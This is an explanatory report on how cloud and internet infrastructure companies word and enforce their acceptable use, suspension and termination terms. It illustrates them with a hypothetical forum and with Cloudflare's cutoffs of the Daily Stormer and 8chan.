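# How cloud and internet infrastructure companies enforce acceptable use policies and cut off customers

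## What infrastructure providers supply and how they can cut a customer off

Infrastructure providers supply computing, storage, hosting or network protection to other organisations. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle mainly rent out computers and storage space. Cloudflare mainly stands between other people's websites and the public, and shields those sites from attack. Every customer accepts a contract that includes an acceptable use policy (AUP), which lists what the customer may not do with the service. The provider can cut off a customer who breaks the AUP, in some cases before asking for an explanation.

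Most people never deal with these companies directly, but much of what they use online depends on them. The UK competition authority's *Summary of final decision* (July 2025) put AWS's and Microsoft's shares of the British market for rented infrastructure at 30 to 40% each, and noted that AI development also runs on cloud services. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, and a colleague, Starzak, wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* (2022) that more than 20% of the web relied directly on the company. Public argument about removing content has centred on Facebook and YouTube, but a law journal article, *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (2025), treats infrastructure companies' decisions as equally important and largely overlooked. Each of these decisions has higher stakes than a social network's ban on one user, because dropping a customer can take down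 a whole site and everyone on it.

### One forum and its suppliers

A hypothetical discussion forum called Tidewater has 40,000 members and a staff of three. It owns no machines, so it buys the infrastructure it needs from other companies.

Tidewater rents hosting from AWS, whose servers run the forum's software and store its posts, photographs and member accounts. If AWS withdraws hosting, visitors get an error message and staff cannot reach their own database. Squire's *Bad Gateway*, a study for the Anti-Defamation League of four extremist sites that lost services, identifies only two options for a site in that position, finding another supplier or closing. Tidewater's chances of restoring the forum depend heavily on whether it kept a recent copy of its data somewhere else. The AWS Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for backups.

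Tidewater also sends posts in Portuguese to a language model that AWS operates, and gets English translations back. This is a managed AI service, meaning the provider runs the model and the customer pays to use it. If AWS withdraws it, only the translations stop. The AWS Service Terms add a separate responsible AI policy for AI services that AWS itself provides. On a plain reading, that policy would not apply to a customer who rents bare servers and trains its own model on them.

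Cloudflare sits between the forum and its visitors. It runs a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that passes pages on to visitors and keeps temporary copies of them. The same network absorbs DDoS attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many machines to knock it offline. If Cloudflare drops the forum, Tidewater's pages still exist on the AWS servers, and the staff can point their web address straight at those servers. The forum would work when nobody was attacking it, though perhaps slowly. But anyone with the means to launch an attack could then shut it down, so for a site with determined enemies, losing protection may have much the same effect as losing its host.

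Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* answers complaints about such sites by saying, correctly, that the company cannot remove content it does not host. In *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds*, a 2019 post on Cloudflare's blog, Paine added that the company can withdraw protection only from a whole domain or subdomain, so acting on one bad upload would remove protection from every other member of a forum. But the same post describes Cloudflare putting a warning page in front of a single fraudulent page on a hacked site and leaving the rest alone. Prince and Starzak also wrote that Cloudflare will restrict content within one country when a court there orders it. A CDN therefore cannot delete a page it does not host, but it can restrict access to one, so the choice between doing nothing and dropping the whole site is partly Cloudflare's policy rather than a technical limit.

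Tidewater's last supplier is the company that registered its name, tidewater.example. A registrar sells domain names to the public, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .org or .uk. ARTICLE 19 (2026), a freedom of expression organisation, explains that suspending a name cuts off every page under it, along with the email, but deletes nothing. After a suspension, Tidewater's AWS servers would keep running and AWS would keep billing for them. Tidewater could register a new name, but it could not announce the change to its members from its old email address.

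A customer can at first mistake a suspension for a technical fault. ARTICLE 19 recounts that in July 2020 the registry for India's domain names disabled the domains of three Indian youth organisations without warning. The organisations, which were campaigning against a change to environmental law, lost their websites and email. They tried other computers and browsers, and one suspected a problem with its server.

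Lawyers and engineers often picture these services as a stack. *Can a Controversial User Really Get Kicked off the Internet?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, puts websites and apps at the top, hosting and cloud companies in the middle, and domain names, numerical addresses and network connections at the bottom. Deplatforming means withdrawing a service from a customer because of what the customer or its users say or do. The post uses "deep deplatforming" for deplatforming that targets a site's suppliers. Services lower in the stack have fewer substitutes. Tidewater could switch to another host, or buy servers if it had the money and the skill, but the public internet has only one domain name system.

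Cloudflare uses a similar picture to argue that complaints should go near the top, to whoever can remove one page and leave the rest. This is a sound reason to prefer a host over a registrar. It helps much less when the forum's owner wants the offending page to stay up and the host does not care, because Cloudflare's process forwards the complaint to those two parties, who are the least likely to act on it.

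### What the customer has agreed to

When Tidewater's staff clicked "I Accept" on the AWS website, they agreed to at least six documents. The main one is the customer agreement, which sets the rules on suspension, termination and liability. It includes the others by reference, so they also bind the customer. One of these is the AUP, a short document that AWS last changed in July 2021. Its six prohibitions range from fraud and spam to inciting violence. Another is the service terms, a much longer document with rules for particular products, which AWS updated in May 2026.

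Under the AWS agreement, the customer agreement prevails over the acceptable use policy (AUP) where the two conflict, and the service terms prevail over the customer agreement. Someone who reads only the AUP to find out whether a forum is safe from being cut off could therefore miss terms that override it. AWS can also change any of these documents by posting a new version. Some customers have a different contract, since the AWS Service Terms allow for an "other agreement" in place of the standard one.

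Tidewater's members have not signed these terms, but their conduct can put the forum in breach of them. The AUP forbids customers to "facilitate or allow" prohibited uses by others, and the AWS agreement treats a customer as having done whatever it permits someone else to do. A customer who learns that one of its users has violated the terms must suspend that user's access immediately. This is partly for practical reasons, since AWS has no contract with the members and may not know who they are, while Tidewater can delete a post or ban an account in seconds. The terms also protect AWS financially, because the customer must cover AWS's losses if a third party brings a claim over what the members did.

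Providers do not necessarily cut off a forum over one bad post. In deciding whether a customer has broken the AUP, AWS may consider the customer's willingness to comply and its procedures for finding and removing prohibited material. Google advises customers who host other people's content to publish rules, give the public a way to report violations, and deal with alerts promptly. Prince and Starzak gave the example of a shopping platform with millions of merchants, which Cloudflare would not automatically cut off if one merchant broke Cloudflare's hosting rules. Two forums that carry the same threat could therefore fare differently if only one has working moderators, and the provider decides how much moderation is enough.

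### Four ways to act

The mildest measure is to remove a single item. If a member uploads a pirated film, the AWS Service Terms say that AWS notifies Tidewater and may remove the file itself if Tidewater does not act within two business days. AWS can act first and give notice afterwards if the content is illegal or threatens the service. Removing a forum post can be harder, because the post is an entry in Tidewater's own database, which AWS may have no practical way to edit. If AWS cannot remove an item, the terms allow it to suspend the service instead.

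A provider can also disable one service and leave the others running. Tidewater sends its password resets and notifications through SES, Amazon's bulk email service. According to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, AWS puts an account under review when 5% or more of its messages bounce, meaning they fail permanently, for instance because the address does not exist. At 10%, AWS may pause all email from the account. Tidewater's members would then be unable to reset forgotten passwords, but those who could still log in could keep posting.

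Suspension of an account is a much larger step. The provider switches off the customer's access while the contract continues, and under the AWS agreement so do the charges. How much goes dark depends on what exactly the provider suspends. Google's *Project suspension guidelines* describe several levels:

- a single project, which stops all the work running inside it;
- a person's Google Cloud account, which shuts that person out of every cloud project but leaves Gmail working;
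- a billing account, which stops every resource that draws on it;
- a whole Google account, which takes Drive and Photos too.

A project with only one owner can go down because of something that owner did elsewhere. Google recommends having more than one.

Termination ends the contract. AWS can terminate for any reason with 30 days' notice, and immediately for some breaches. After an ordinary termination, the customer has another 30 days to retrieve its data if it has paid its bills. AWS doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause. Tidewater's members can't tell a suspended forum from a terminated one, and the difference also shrinks for its staff over time, because Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension.

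AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a help page, describe suspension as rare and say that AWS tries to disable only the specific resource that holds the prohibited material. The customer agreement does not repeat this description of AWS's practice, and it allows AWS to suspend "any portion or all" of the services. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 covers action on hosted content separately from terminations. It also separates terminations that Cloudflare chose to make from those that a US court ordered.

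### From complaint to decision

Anyone can report Tidewater to AWS, even if they aren't an AWS customer. The reporter gives the page's address and the reason for objecting to it, and AWS's Trust & Safety team reviews the report. Other cases begin without a complaint. Google's *Policy violations FAQ* describes algorithms that scan for malicious-looking projects and trigger a warning to the owner.

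Next comes the notice, normally an email. The one from AWS contains the original report and sometimes technical logs, according to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*. Tidewater can fix the problem, dispute the report, or ask for more time, which AWS treats as exceptional. AWS warns on a help page that it may block resources or suspend the account if it gets no reply within 24 hours, but its service terms give a customer two business days to take down an item. The two periods may be meant for different situations, but a staff of three that finds a notice on a Saturday morning would be wise to assume the shorter one. Under the customer agreement, an email also counts as received as soon as AWS sends it.

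The people who send an abuse notice usually also decide the appeal. At AWS, the Trust & Safety team reads the customer's reply, and ordinary support staff cannot help. At Google, a team member reviews the appeal, within two business days according to the company's FAQ, but in a security emergency Google may suspend the project before the customer can appeal. In the same FAQ, Google says it is "extremely rare" for its algorithms to mistake legitimate activity for abuse, but gives no figure. In comments under the AWS help page, one customer complained that the process does nothing about false spam reports, and another described months of generic answers. Neither these two comments nor Google's assurance is enough to establish how common such problems are.

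The person who complained learns even less. AWS tells reporters when it has resolved a case but discloses nothing about the customer. Most enforcement therefore leaves no public trace, and the well-documented cases are the ones in which the customer, the provider or a journalist chose to make the dispute public. They are not a fair sample. They can still be compared with one another, by putting the same questions to each:

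- What triggered the decision: a complaint, an automated flag, press coverage, a court order?
- Who made it, and was it a routine matter for an abuse team or a personal choice by an executive?
- What evidence did that person have, and had anyone outside the company checked it?
- How much notice did the customer get before the service stopped?
- Was there a cure period, meaning time to fix the breach before the provider could act, and was the breach one that the customer was able to fix?
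- Could the customer appeal, and to anyone other than the people who had decided?
- What did the customer do next, and was it back online in hours, in months or not at all?

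## What the five companies' terms say

Tidewater's staff accepted AWS's terms when they chose AWS as their host. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Cloudflare would each have offered different terms. The five contracts differ less than they first appear to, because a clause that gives the customer time to fix a problem is often near one that lets the company act immediately.

### Which version applies

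AWS last changed its AUP on 1 July 2021 and its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. The June change moved customers in Mexico to a local AWS company, according to AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026), so a recent date does not necessarily mean a new rule. The wording on removing content comes from the AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, has since recorded versions of 17 and 20 August. The two differ only in a list of generative AI products. All these texts are newer than the ones in force when AWS suspended the social network Parler in January 2021.

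Google's main contract is the *Google Cloud Terms of Service*, which Google (2025) reissued on 13 October when it brought its office software under the same agreement. The contract's change log (Google, 2026) lists four further revisions up to June 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026) compared the June text with a version dated 2 September. Neither source shows any change to the clauses on suspension for misuse, though the September version changed the termination clause. ConductAtlas' *Services must not violate AUP* (2026) records a newer version dated 12 October 2026.

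Microsoft publishes its AUP in its Product Terms, on an undated web page. Subscribers keep the version that was in force when they bought or last renewed. Customers who pay by usage have less protection from changes because their terms are whatever is current at the start of each billing period, according to a reseller's copy of a Microsoft cloud agreement.

Oracle's cloud services agreement has the version code 062223, which appears to stand for 22 June 2023. Oracle's service descriptions link to the US edition of that version. Cloudflare's rules depend on which of its products the customer uses. Its executives Prince and Starzak explained this division in 2022.

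| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited uses** | Six, including promoting violence; cryptocurrency mining banned in the service terms | Nine for all customers, with extra rules for office software and maps; mining needs written approval | Twelve, mostly about misuse of the service itself; mining banned; violence not named |
| **Standard for suspension** | AWS "reasonably" determines that a ground exists | Google becomes aware of an AUP violation, or the customer is in breach of listed restrictions | A violation of the AUP, and only as far as "reasonably necessary" |
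| **Notice** | Can arrive at the moment of suspension | A request to correct the violation, unless Google suspends at once | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately |
| **Cure period before suspension** | Two business days for prohibited content, with exceptions; otherwise none | 24 hours; none for an immediate suspension | No fixed period |
| **Termination** | Any reason, 30 days' notice; at once in some cases | Any reason, 30 days' notice; at once if Google reasonably decides a breach is incurable | Left to the customer's licensing agreement, apart from some regulatory cases |
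| **Data retrieval** | 30 days if bills are paid, but not after termination for cause or at a government's request | Access ends with the contract unless another term provides otherwise | Left to other parts of the contract |
| **Appeal** | Reply to the abuse team; then arbitration or court | Appeals page; then the courts, usually in California | None in the AUP |
| **Liability cap** | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | Left to the customer's licensing agreement |

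### What customers may not do

The AWS policy fits on a page. A customer may not use AWS, or let others use it:

- to break the law or commit fraud;
- to infringe "the rights of others";
- to threaten, promote or call for violence, terrorism or "other serious harm";
- for anything that promotes the sexual exploitation or abuse of children;
- to attack the security or availability of someone's network, computer or software;
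- to send spam.

Much of this is a crime in most countries, and the policy clearly covers a customer who runs a phishing site. The harder cases fall under two phrases. "The rights of others" could mean copyright, privacy or reputation, and the policy doesn't specify whose law defines them. It doesn't define "other serious harm" either. Because that phrase follows violence and terrorism, a customer could argue that it covers only harm of similar gravity, but AWS makes the first decision.

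The archived 1 July 2025 version of Google's AUP had eight prohibitions. On 13 October 2025 Google added a ninth, against testing or reverse-engineering its services to find weaknesses or to evade filters. It also added a warning that breaking the AUP may lead to suspension or termination, and rules for office software, such as a ban on sharing one user account among several people. In the version of 9 February 2026, Google extended the office rules to Cloud Identity, its product for managing users' logins. The current policy also covers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and has a section for customers of Google's mapping service.

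The October 2025 entry in Google's change log describes the office rules but omits the new ban on testing, which applies to everyone. A customer who relied on the log would have missed the ban, which was probably the more important change for a company that does security research on Google's cloud.

Microsoft's policy differs from the other four. Most of its twelve items protect Microsoft, by barring customers from scraping data from its services, copying their functions, extracting the weights of its AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) or getting round technical limits. The policy doesn't mention violence, terrorism or child abuse, but covers them through bans on violating the rights of others and on any use that breaks a law, regulation or "governmental order or decree". A forum full of lawful but hateful posts is therefore easier to defend under Microsoft's wording than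 under AWS's. But a government that dislikes a site can put it in breach of Microsoft's policy by issuing an order against it.

AWS, Microsoft and Google all restrict cryptocurrency mining, which means running computers to earn units of a digital currency. AWS and Microsoft ban it without exception, while Google permits it with prior written approval. The AWS ban is a single sentence in the service terms and does not appear in the AUP. Unlike most of the other clauses, these restrict a kind of computing whether or not it harms anyone, so even a legal mining business can breach them. The bans may also help to detect break-ins, since mining on a customer's project usually follows a theft of login credentials, according to a Google help page. They also show that a provider can rule out a type of workload by contract, which is relevant to AI training.

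For AI products, the companies add further rules. The *AWS Responsible AI Policy*, which AWS (2025) last updated on 13 January, prohibits seven uses:

- intentional disinformation or deception;
- violations of privacy, including unlawful tracking;
- imitating a person's voice or likeness without consent;
- harm to or abuse of minors;
- harassing or harming people, or encouraging others to;
- getting round safety filters;
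- performing a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

It also requires human oversight, testing and other safeguards when a customer uses AI for consequential decisions, such as a diagnosis or a dismissal, and customers must describe their intended uses if AWS asks. But the policy covers only AI services, features and third-party models "that we provide". Tidewater would break it by using AWS's managed model to write false news stories. If Tidewater wrote the same stories with a freely available model on an ordinary rented server, only the general terms would apply. The AUP has no item on disinformation itself, so AWS would have to show fraud, illegality or a violation of somebody's rights.

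The evidence available to a provider also differs between these two arrangements. Google runs automated tools over its generative AI services and may record a customer's prompts to review a suspected violation. Microsoft may also run automated classifiers, and can limit access to an AI service if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that a customer broke the rules. On rented servers, Google reserves the right to inspect a customer's applications and data to investigate a possible AUP violation. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or obey the law, but its service terms require customers to hand over information about their content on request.

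### When a company may switch off the service

AWS's main clause, section 4.1 of the customer agreement, lets it suspend any or all services "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably" determines that one of four grounds exists. The first is use of the service that poses a security risk, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or any third party to legal liability, or could be fraudulent. The others are a material breach of the agreement, an unpaid bill, and insolvency or a similar collapse of the customer's business.

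"Reasonably" is the customer's main protection in this clause, because it lets an arbitrator or judge test whether a sensible company might have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. But because the clause also says "could", AWS only has to determine that Tidewater might expose someone to liability, and a letter from a lawyer with a weak case may be enough for that.

The clause also overlaps with section 1.4 of the service terms, which gives a customer two business days to take down prohibited content. AWS may skip the wait if the content is illegal or threatens the service, or if a court or government body asks for its removal. It may suspend services only to the extent that it cannot remove the content itself. Tidewater would argue that 1.4 is the specific rule for prohibited content, and that the service terms prevail over the customer agreement where they conflict. AWS could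 reply that there is no conflict, because 1.4 deals with items of content and 4.1 deals with how the customer uses the service. Neither document settles the point, so a lawyer might advise against relying on either reading.

Google's terms raise an equivalent problem that is easier to resolve, but the answer is worse for the customer. Under section 4.1, Google notifies the customer of an AUP violation, asks for a correction, and may suspend only if 24 hours pass without one. But section 4.2 lets Google suspend immediately in certain cases, "notwithstanding" section 4.1. One of those cases is a breach of section 3.3, which forbids any use "in violation of the AUP". So every violation that qualifies for the 24 hours also qualifies for immediate suspension. The word "notwithstanding" makes it difficult for a customer to object that this reading leaves the 24-hour clause with no effect, although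 courts generally dislike such readings. It is safer to treat the 24 hours as Google's normal practice than as a right.

Google's terms have two advantages over AWS's suspension clause. Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the customer has resolved its cause and, unless the law forbids it, to explain the reason on request. Google's terms also require customers who mainly host other people's content to follow the moderation advice in Google's help pages. Tidewater would be in breach if it ignored its inbox, even if every post on the forum were harmless.

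Microsoft sets no deadline in hours or days. It promises reasonable notice unless it "believes" that immediate suspension is necessary, and it promises to suspend only as far as reasonably necessary. The second promise gives customers a basis in the text to object if, for example, a problem in one storage folder leads Microsoft to suspend their database too. AWS's rule on prohibited content has a similar limit, but AWS's broader power under section 4.1 and Google's suspension clauses do not.

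Oracle's wording leaves the decision more clearly to the company. Law Insider's *Suspension for Ongoing Harm Sample Clauses* includes a clause from Oracle subscription agreements, which are separate from Oracle's main cloud services agreement. The clause lets Oracle suspend service if it "believes" there is a violation of the AUP, and doesn't require that belief to be reasonable. Oracle gives advance notice when that is reasonably practicable and lawful, and makes reasonable efforts to restore the service promptly once it decides the problem is over. Unusually, it also keeps the customer's data available during the suspension, as the data stood on the day service was cut off. This could matter more to Tidewater than the wording of the AWS agreement, because a forum that can still reach its posts can move them to another host while it disputes the suspension.

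An Oracle customer may also have to read other companies' rules. The July 2026 edition of Oracle's service descriptions has separate appendices for the AI company xAI's acceptable use policy, Cloudflare's terms of use and Google's service terms. A customer who buys one of these companies' products through Oracle could follow Oracle's rules and still break the other company's.

Cloudflare distinguishes between hosting a site and protecting it. Prince and Starzak wrote in 2022 that Cloudflare may remove illegal or harmful content that it hosts, including content that discloses sensitive personal information or incites violence. Where Cloudflare only protects a site that someone else hosts, they argued that withdrawing protection because of what the site publishes was the wrong policy, and compared it to a telephone company cutting off a caller for saying awful things. If Tidewater used Cloudflare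 to protect its whole site but stored its photographs at Cloudflare and its posts at AWS, Cloudflare would apply its content rules to the photographs and leave the posts to AWS. This distinction is a company policy set out in a blog post, and Cloudflare can depart from it more easily than from a contractual promise.

### Ending the contract

Under section 5.2 of its agreement, AWS may terminate the contract for a material breach that the customer has left uncured for 30 days after notice. It may terminate immediately if it has a right to suspend the customer and the problem either cannot be remedied or has gone unremedied for 30 days after the suspension.

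The same section lets AWS terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice, so the tests of cause, including the word "reasonably", protect a customer for about a month. Google has the same right over its cloud platform. Both companies promise 12 months' notice, with some exceptions, before withdrawing an important feature, so a customer can get much more warning before losing a feature than before losing its account.

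If AWS terminates an account without a reason, a customer who has paid its bills still has 30 days to collect its data. AWS doesn't promise this after termination for cause, or when it terminates because a technology partner has withdrawn or "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". A customer who has done nothing wrong could therefore lose the service and the promised access to its data on the same day.

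The word "requests" allows AWS to end the contract after only an informal request from a government. Elsewhere in the agreement, AWS promises not to give a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. An official who could not make AWS hand over Tidewater's database could therefore still ask AWS to drop the forum, and the agreement would allow AWS to do so but not require it.

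Google's terms moved closer to AWS's in September 2026. Until then, either side had 30 days to cure a material breach before the other could terminate. ConductAtlas found that the 2 September version lets Google terminate at once if it reasonably determines that the customer's breach cannot be cured. Customers gained no matching right against Google. Which breaches cannot be cured is open to argument. A customer can pay an overdue bill or delete a file, but it can't undo a fraud that has already cost someone money or, on a strict view, the publication of a threat.

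Microsoft's Product Terms leave ordinary termination to the customer's licensing agreement. But they let Microsoft end a service in a country where it faces government rules that don't apply to businesses in general, if those rules make it a hardship to continue the service or appear to conflict with Microsoft's terms. Affected customers get a credit for what they have prepaid.

### Challenging the decision

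The first step is to appeal to the company. At Google, the customer must explain what caused the problem, how they fixed it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had broken into the project. These questions suit a customer whose account a criminal has hijacked, but they work rather poorly for one who denies any violation, because Google expects customers to fix the problem before they appeal.

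If that fails, the customer can take legal action, but the options depend heavily on where the customer signed up. A customer of Amazon Web Services, Inc., the US company, must go to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge, unless the claim is small enough for a small claims court. The customer must first mail a letter to AWS's agent in Tumwater, Washington. The arbitrator can order AWS to take actions such as restoring an account, but must follow the terms of the agreement in deciding whether to do so. Customers of AWS's company for Europe, the Middle East and Africa go to court. In several other countries, including India, Brazil and Australia, the AWS agreement requires both sides to keep even the existence of an arbitration secret. Most Google customers must sue in Santa Clara County, California.

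A customer is unlikely to recover enough money to make the effort worthwhile. If Tidewater pays AWS $900 a month, it can recover at most $10,800, a year's fees for the services concerned. It may get less, because the agreement separately excludes lost profits, lost customers, the value of the content and the unavailability of the service, which are a suspended forum's main losses. Google also caps its liability at 12 months' fees and excludes lost revenue. For AWS customers in the European Union, neither the cap nor the exclusions apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

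Even a public complaint carries some risk. The AWS agreement bars customers from making any public communication about the agreement or their use of the services, even after termination. A customer that writes an angry blog post after AWS cuts it off is therefore arguably in breach. Suing over the post would bring AWS more bad publicity than the post did, so the clause may matter mostly to cautious companies whose lawyers read it, and their disputes are the least likely to become known. Google has a similar rule, but it binds both sides and is not among the clauses that outlast the contract.

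### A map of home addresses

Suppose a Tidewater member posts a map of the homes of nine councillors who voted to close a hospital, using addresses from a public register. The member writes under the map that these people should not enjoy a quiet weekend. The post contains no explicit threat, and other members disagree about whether it calls for protest or intimidation. A councillor complains to the forum's host.

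At AWS, the complaint could rest on three phrases. Publishing the addresses might violate "the rights of others", depending on the country's privacy law. A ruined weekend is probably not "serious harm" of the same order as terrorism, but a brick through a window might be, and the post could be read as encouraging someone to throw one. If both arguments fail, AWS can use section 4.1, under which it need only decide whether the map could expose someone to liability. Tidewater's best defense would be its moderation record, since AWS may consider a customer's procedures when deciding whether a violation occurred.

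Google forbids any "invasive" purpose. Its policy doesn't define the word, but it fits the map well. Google's general rules don't mention harassment, but the section on maps does. If Tidewater drew the map with Google's mapping service, the post would be subject to a ban on activities that "disparage, discriminate, or harass", and criticism of a councillor could count as disparagement. That ban would not apply if the member used another company's software, even though the councillors would be in the same position.

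Microsoft's wording supports the complaint least. Its AUP mentions neither violence nor harassment, so the councillor would have to identify a law the map breaks or a right it violates. If Microsoft did find a violation, Tidewater could insist on a suspension no wider than necessary, which should mean the map and not the whole forum. The wording matters less under Oracle's clause, because Oracle only has to believe there is a violation. Tidewater would, however, keep access to its data while it tried to change Oracle's mind.

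Cloudflare's answer depends on whether it stores the image. If it does, its hosting rules cover the disclosure of sensitive personal information, and Cloudflare would have to decide whether an address in a public register is sensitive. The address may become sensitive when it appears with eight others and an invitation to disturb the occupants. If Cloudflare only shields the forum, it usually passes the complaint to Tidewater and its host.

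A careful reviewer at any of the five companies could defend leaving the map up, and at most of them could also defend taking it down. Tidewater's staff have less freedom. They might win the argument about "invasive" or "serious harm" after a week offline, with no realistic prospect of compensation. Deleting the post takes a few seconds, so they would have good reason to do it even if they believed the member was within the rules.

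## Cloudflare, the Daily Stormer and 8chan, 2017 to 2019

Cloudflare's terms in 2017 let it drop any user of its network at its sole discretion, as its chief executive, Matthew Prince, noted in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*. So when Prince cut off the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, that August, he didn't have to prove a breach or give the site time to fix one. In 2019 he also cut off 8chan, an anonymous message board. Each time he explained the decision on the company's blog the same day, and argued in the post that companies like Cloudflare should not be making such decisions.

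### The Daily Stormer

In 2017 the Daily Stormer became the most-read hate site in the world, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Daily Stormer website goes dark amid chaos* (2019). On 12 August a neo-Nazi drove a car into people protesting a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed Heather Heyer. The site published an article mocking her. GoDaddy, the site's domain registrar, dropped it on 14 August, and Google cancelled the registration when the site's staff tried to move the name there. They then switched to a Russian domain name, which the Russian registrar also suspended, the Hartford Business Journal reported.

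Cloudflare provided its usual delivery and protection for the Daily Stormer but did not host its articles. It also answered the lookups that turn the site's domain name into a numerical address, and hid which company hosted the site. It had been forwarding complaints about the site to the people who ran it, with the complainants' contact details attached. This exposed complainants to harassment, and Cloudflare had since stopped this practice for certain kinds of content, as Gizmodo reported in *Cloudflare is No Longer Protecting Neo-Nazi Site The Daily Stormer*.

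Prince said the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology, rather than an article. In an email to staff, which Uproxx quoted at length in *Cloudflare Bans White Supremacist Website The Daily Stormer, Calls Them 'A**Holes'*, he called the decision "arbitrary" and said it differed from what he had discussed with senior colleagues the day before. He wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood, told the lawyers what was going to happen, and had the Trust & Safety team stop the service, and that "no one should have that power."

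Prince made the decision alone, nobody outside Cloudflare checked his reasons, and the reason he gave had little to do with harm to anyone. Stormfront and The Right Stuff, two other racist sites, still had Cloudflare's protection when Uproxx published the email. The Daily Stormer might have kept its protection too if its staff had said nothing about Cloudflare. The company had dropped customers before, for instance over child abuse images, but never for political reasons, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*. In December Prince told Ars Technica that Cloudflare hadn't had much choice, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare's CEO Has a Plan To Never Censor Hate Speech Again*. The August email is probably better evidence of his reasons, since he wrote it before he had months to reconsider them.

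Attackers took the site offline as soon as Cloudflare stopped protecting it. It came back online with protection from BitMitigate, a small security company that Nick Lim had founded that year in Vancouver, Washington.

### 8chan and El Paso

The programmer Fredrick Brennan started 8chan in 2013 as a less moderated alternative to the message board 4chan. By 2019 Brennan had left, Jim Watkins and his son Ron ran 8chan, and the site had about 15 million visitors a month. On 3 August 2019 a gunman killed more than 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The suspect appears to have posted a manifesto on 8chan minutes earlier. Suspects had done much the same that spring before attacks on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and a synagogue in Poway, California.

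Cloudflare at first defended keeping 8chan as a customer. Prince called this a "moral obligation" in a Guardian interview, which Slashdot's *After 8chan Possibly Linked To Another Shooting, Cloudflare CEO Defends Hosting It* quotes at length. He argued that Cloudflare could flag illegal material to the police, and that 8chan would become more lawless on another network. On Sunday afternoon the company's general counsel, Douglas Kramer, was still telling news outlets that Cloudflare was "largely a neutral utility service". Prince sounded torn when he spoke to Kevin Roose of the New York Times early that afternoon, in an article the NZ Herald also carried. Hours later he called Roose back to say he had decided to cut 8chan off. Slashdot noted the announcement at 8.25 p.m. Pacific time and service was to end at midnight, which gave 8chan's administrators roughly three and a half hours.

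The reversal seems to reflect a new test that Prince set out in *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, rather than any new fact about the shooting. Cloudflare would tolerate content it found reprehensible, but not platforms that "directly inspire tragic events and are lawless by design". Prince conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He told Roose that 8chan differed from Facebook because its operators ignored complaints and sometimes turned them against the people complaining.

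Judging a forum by how its operators behave is fairer than judging it only by what its users post, because any large forum will carry something vile. But "by design" is a claim about intent, and Prince's post supported it mainly with outcomes. 8chan's administrators warned on Twitter that losing Cloudflare would disrupt their email and could delay their replies to law enforcement, according to WHYY's *'Uniquely lawless'*. If that was true, they were answering at least some requests. The point about turning complaints against complainants was also awkward for Cloudflare, which had forwarded complaints about child abuse images to 8chan's administrators and revealed who sent them, as Verdict reported.

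Critics had simpler explanations. IT Pro's *For Cloudflare, is hate speech too profitable to give up?* attributed both terminations to public pressure, and argued that if Cloudflare kept extreme sites in order to monitor them for violence, it should have kept 8chan. Others linked the decision to drop 8chan to Cloudflare's plan to go public that September, though the timing is the only evidence for this. Prince had told the Guardian that from "a pure business perspective" the right answer was to drop 8chan. He meant this to show that Cloudflare wasn't protecting the site for money, but it also means that he had a commercial reason to stop.

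### The suppliers' suppliers

8chan's administrators turned to BitMitigate, which the domain registrar Epik had bought in February. By early Monday the site was at least partly back. But BitMitigate ran on servers that Epik rented from Voxility, and later that morning Voxility dropped Epik as a customer, as Macuk (2019) reported in *BitMitigate becomes new security provider for 8chan*. "Today it had to be us," a Voxility executive said in the Associated Press' *Online providers knock 8chan offline as a result of mass shooting* (2019). 8chan went down again, along with BitMitigate's own website and the Daily Stormer.

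Two or three weeks earlier, Voxility had told the Daily Stormer that it was breaking the company's abuse policies, cut it off for a day, and restored service once the offending content was removed. Nothing in Prince's account suggests that Cloudflare ever gave the site a similar chance to fix the problem. After the El Paso shooting, Voxility abandoned this approach and cut off the middleman, BitMitigate, whose other customers depended on the same servers, whatever they published.

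On the Tuesday, Epik said it would not protect 8chan either, citing "inadequate enforcement" of rules on the site. Its chief executive, Rob Monster, had told NPR about a day earlier that "the Chans are not lawless". In *Epik reverses course, says BitMitigate will not support 8chan*, Macuk (2019) reported that Epik acknowledged losing a "critical network provider" on the Monday. Monster may have changed his mind about 8chan, but he also had a strong business reason to turn it away.

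8chan took three months to come back online, though Prince had expected it to find another supplier quickly, as the Daily Stormer had. It returned on 3 November 2019 as 8kun, with a more prominent promise to remove content that is illegal in the United States and without its most notorious board, according to Engadget's *8chan returns without its most notorious community* (2019). The administrators had tried Alibaba and Tencent in China before a Russian hosting service got them online, and users were posting the same antisemitic material within minutes, as Vice reported in *8chan is back with a new name and QAnon is already posting*. Brennan, who by now wanted the site closed, and other activists contacted its suppliers one after another. Selectel, a Russian company, blocked 8kun the same day they wrote to it, and 8kun moved to another Russian provider, CBS News reported.

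Lim reappeared too, with a new company called VanwaTech. According to Krebs on Security (2020), a security researcher called the owner of CNServers, which was protecting VanwaTech's network from attack, in October 2020, and the owner claimed to be shocked to learn about 8kun. CNServers withdrew its service, and the company that connected VanwaTech to the internet moved its traffic to DDoS-Guard, a Russian firm, according to Netcraft. The companies in this chain had no contract with 8kun's operators and little reason to have read the site, and some of them took only a day to decide.

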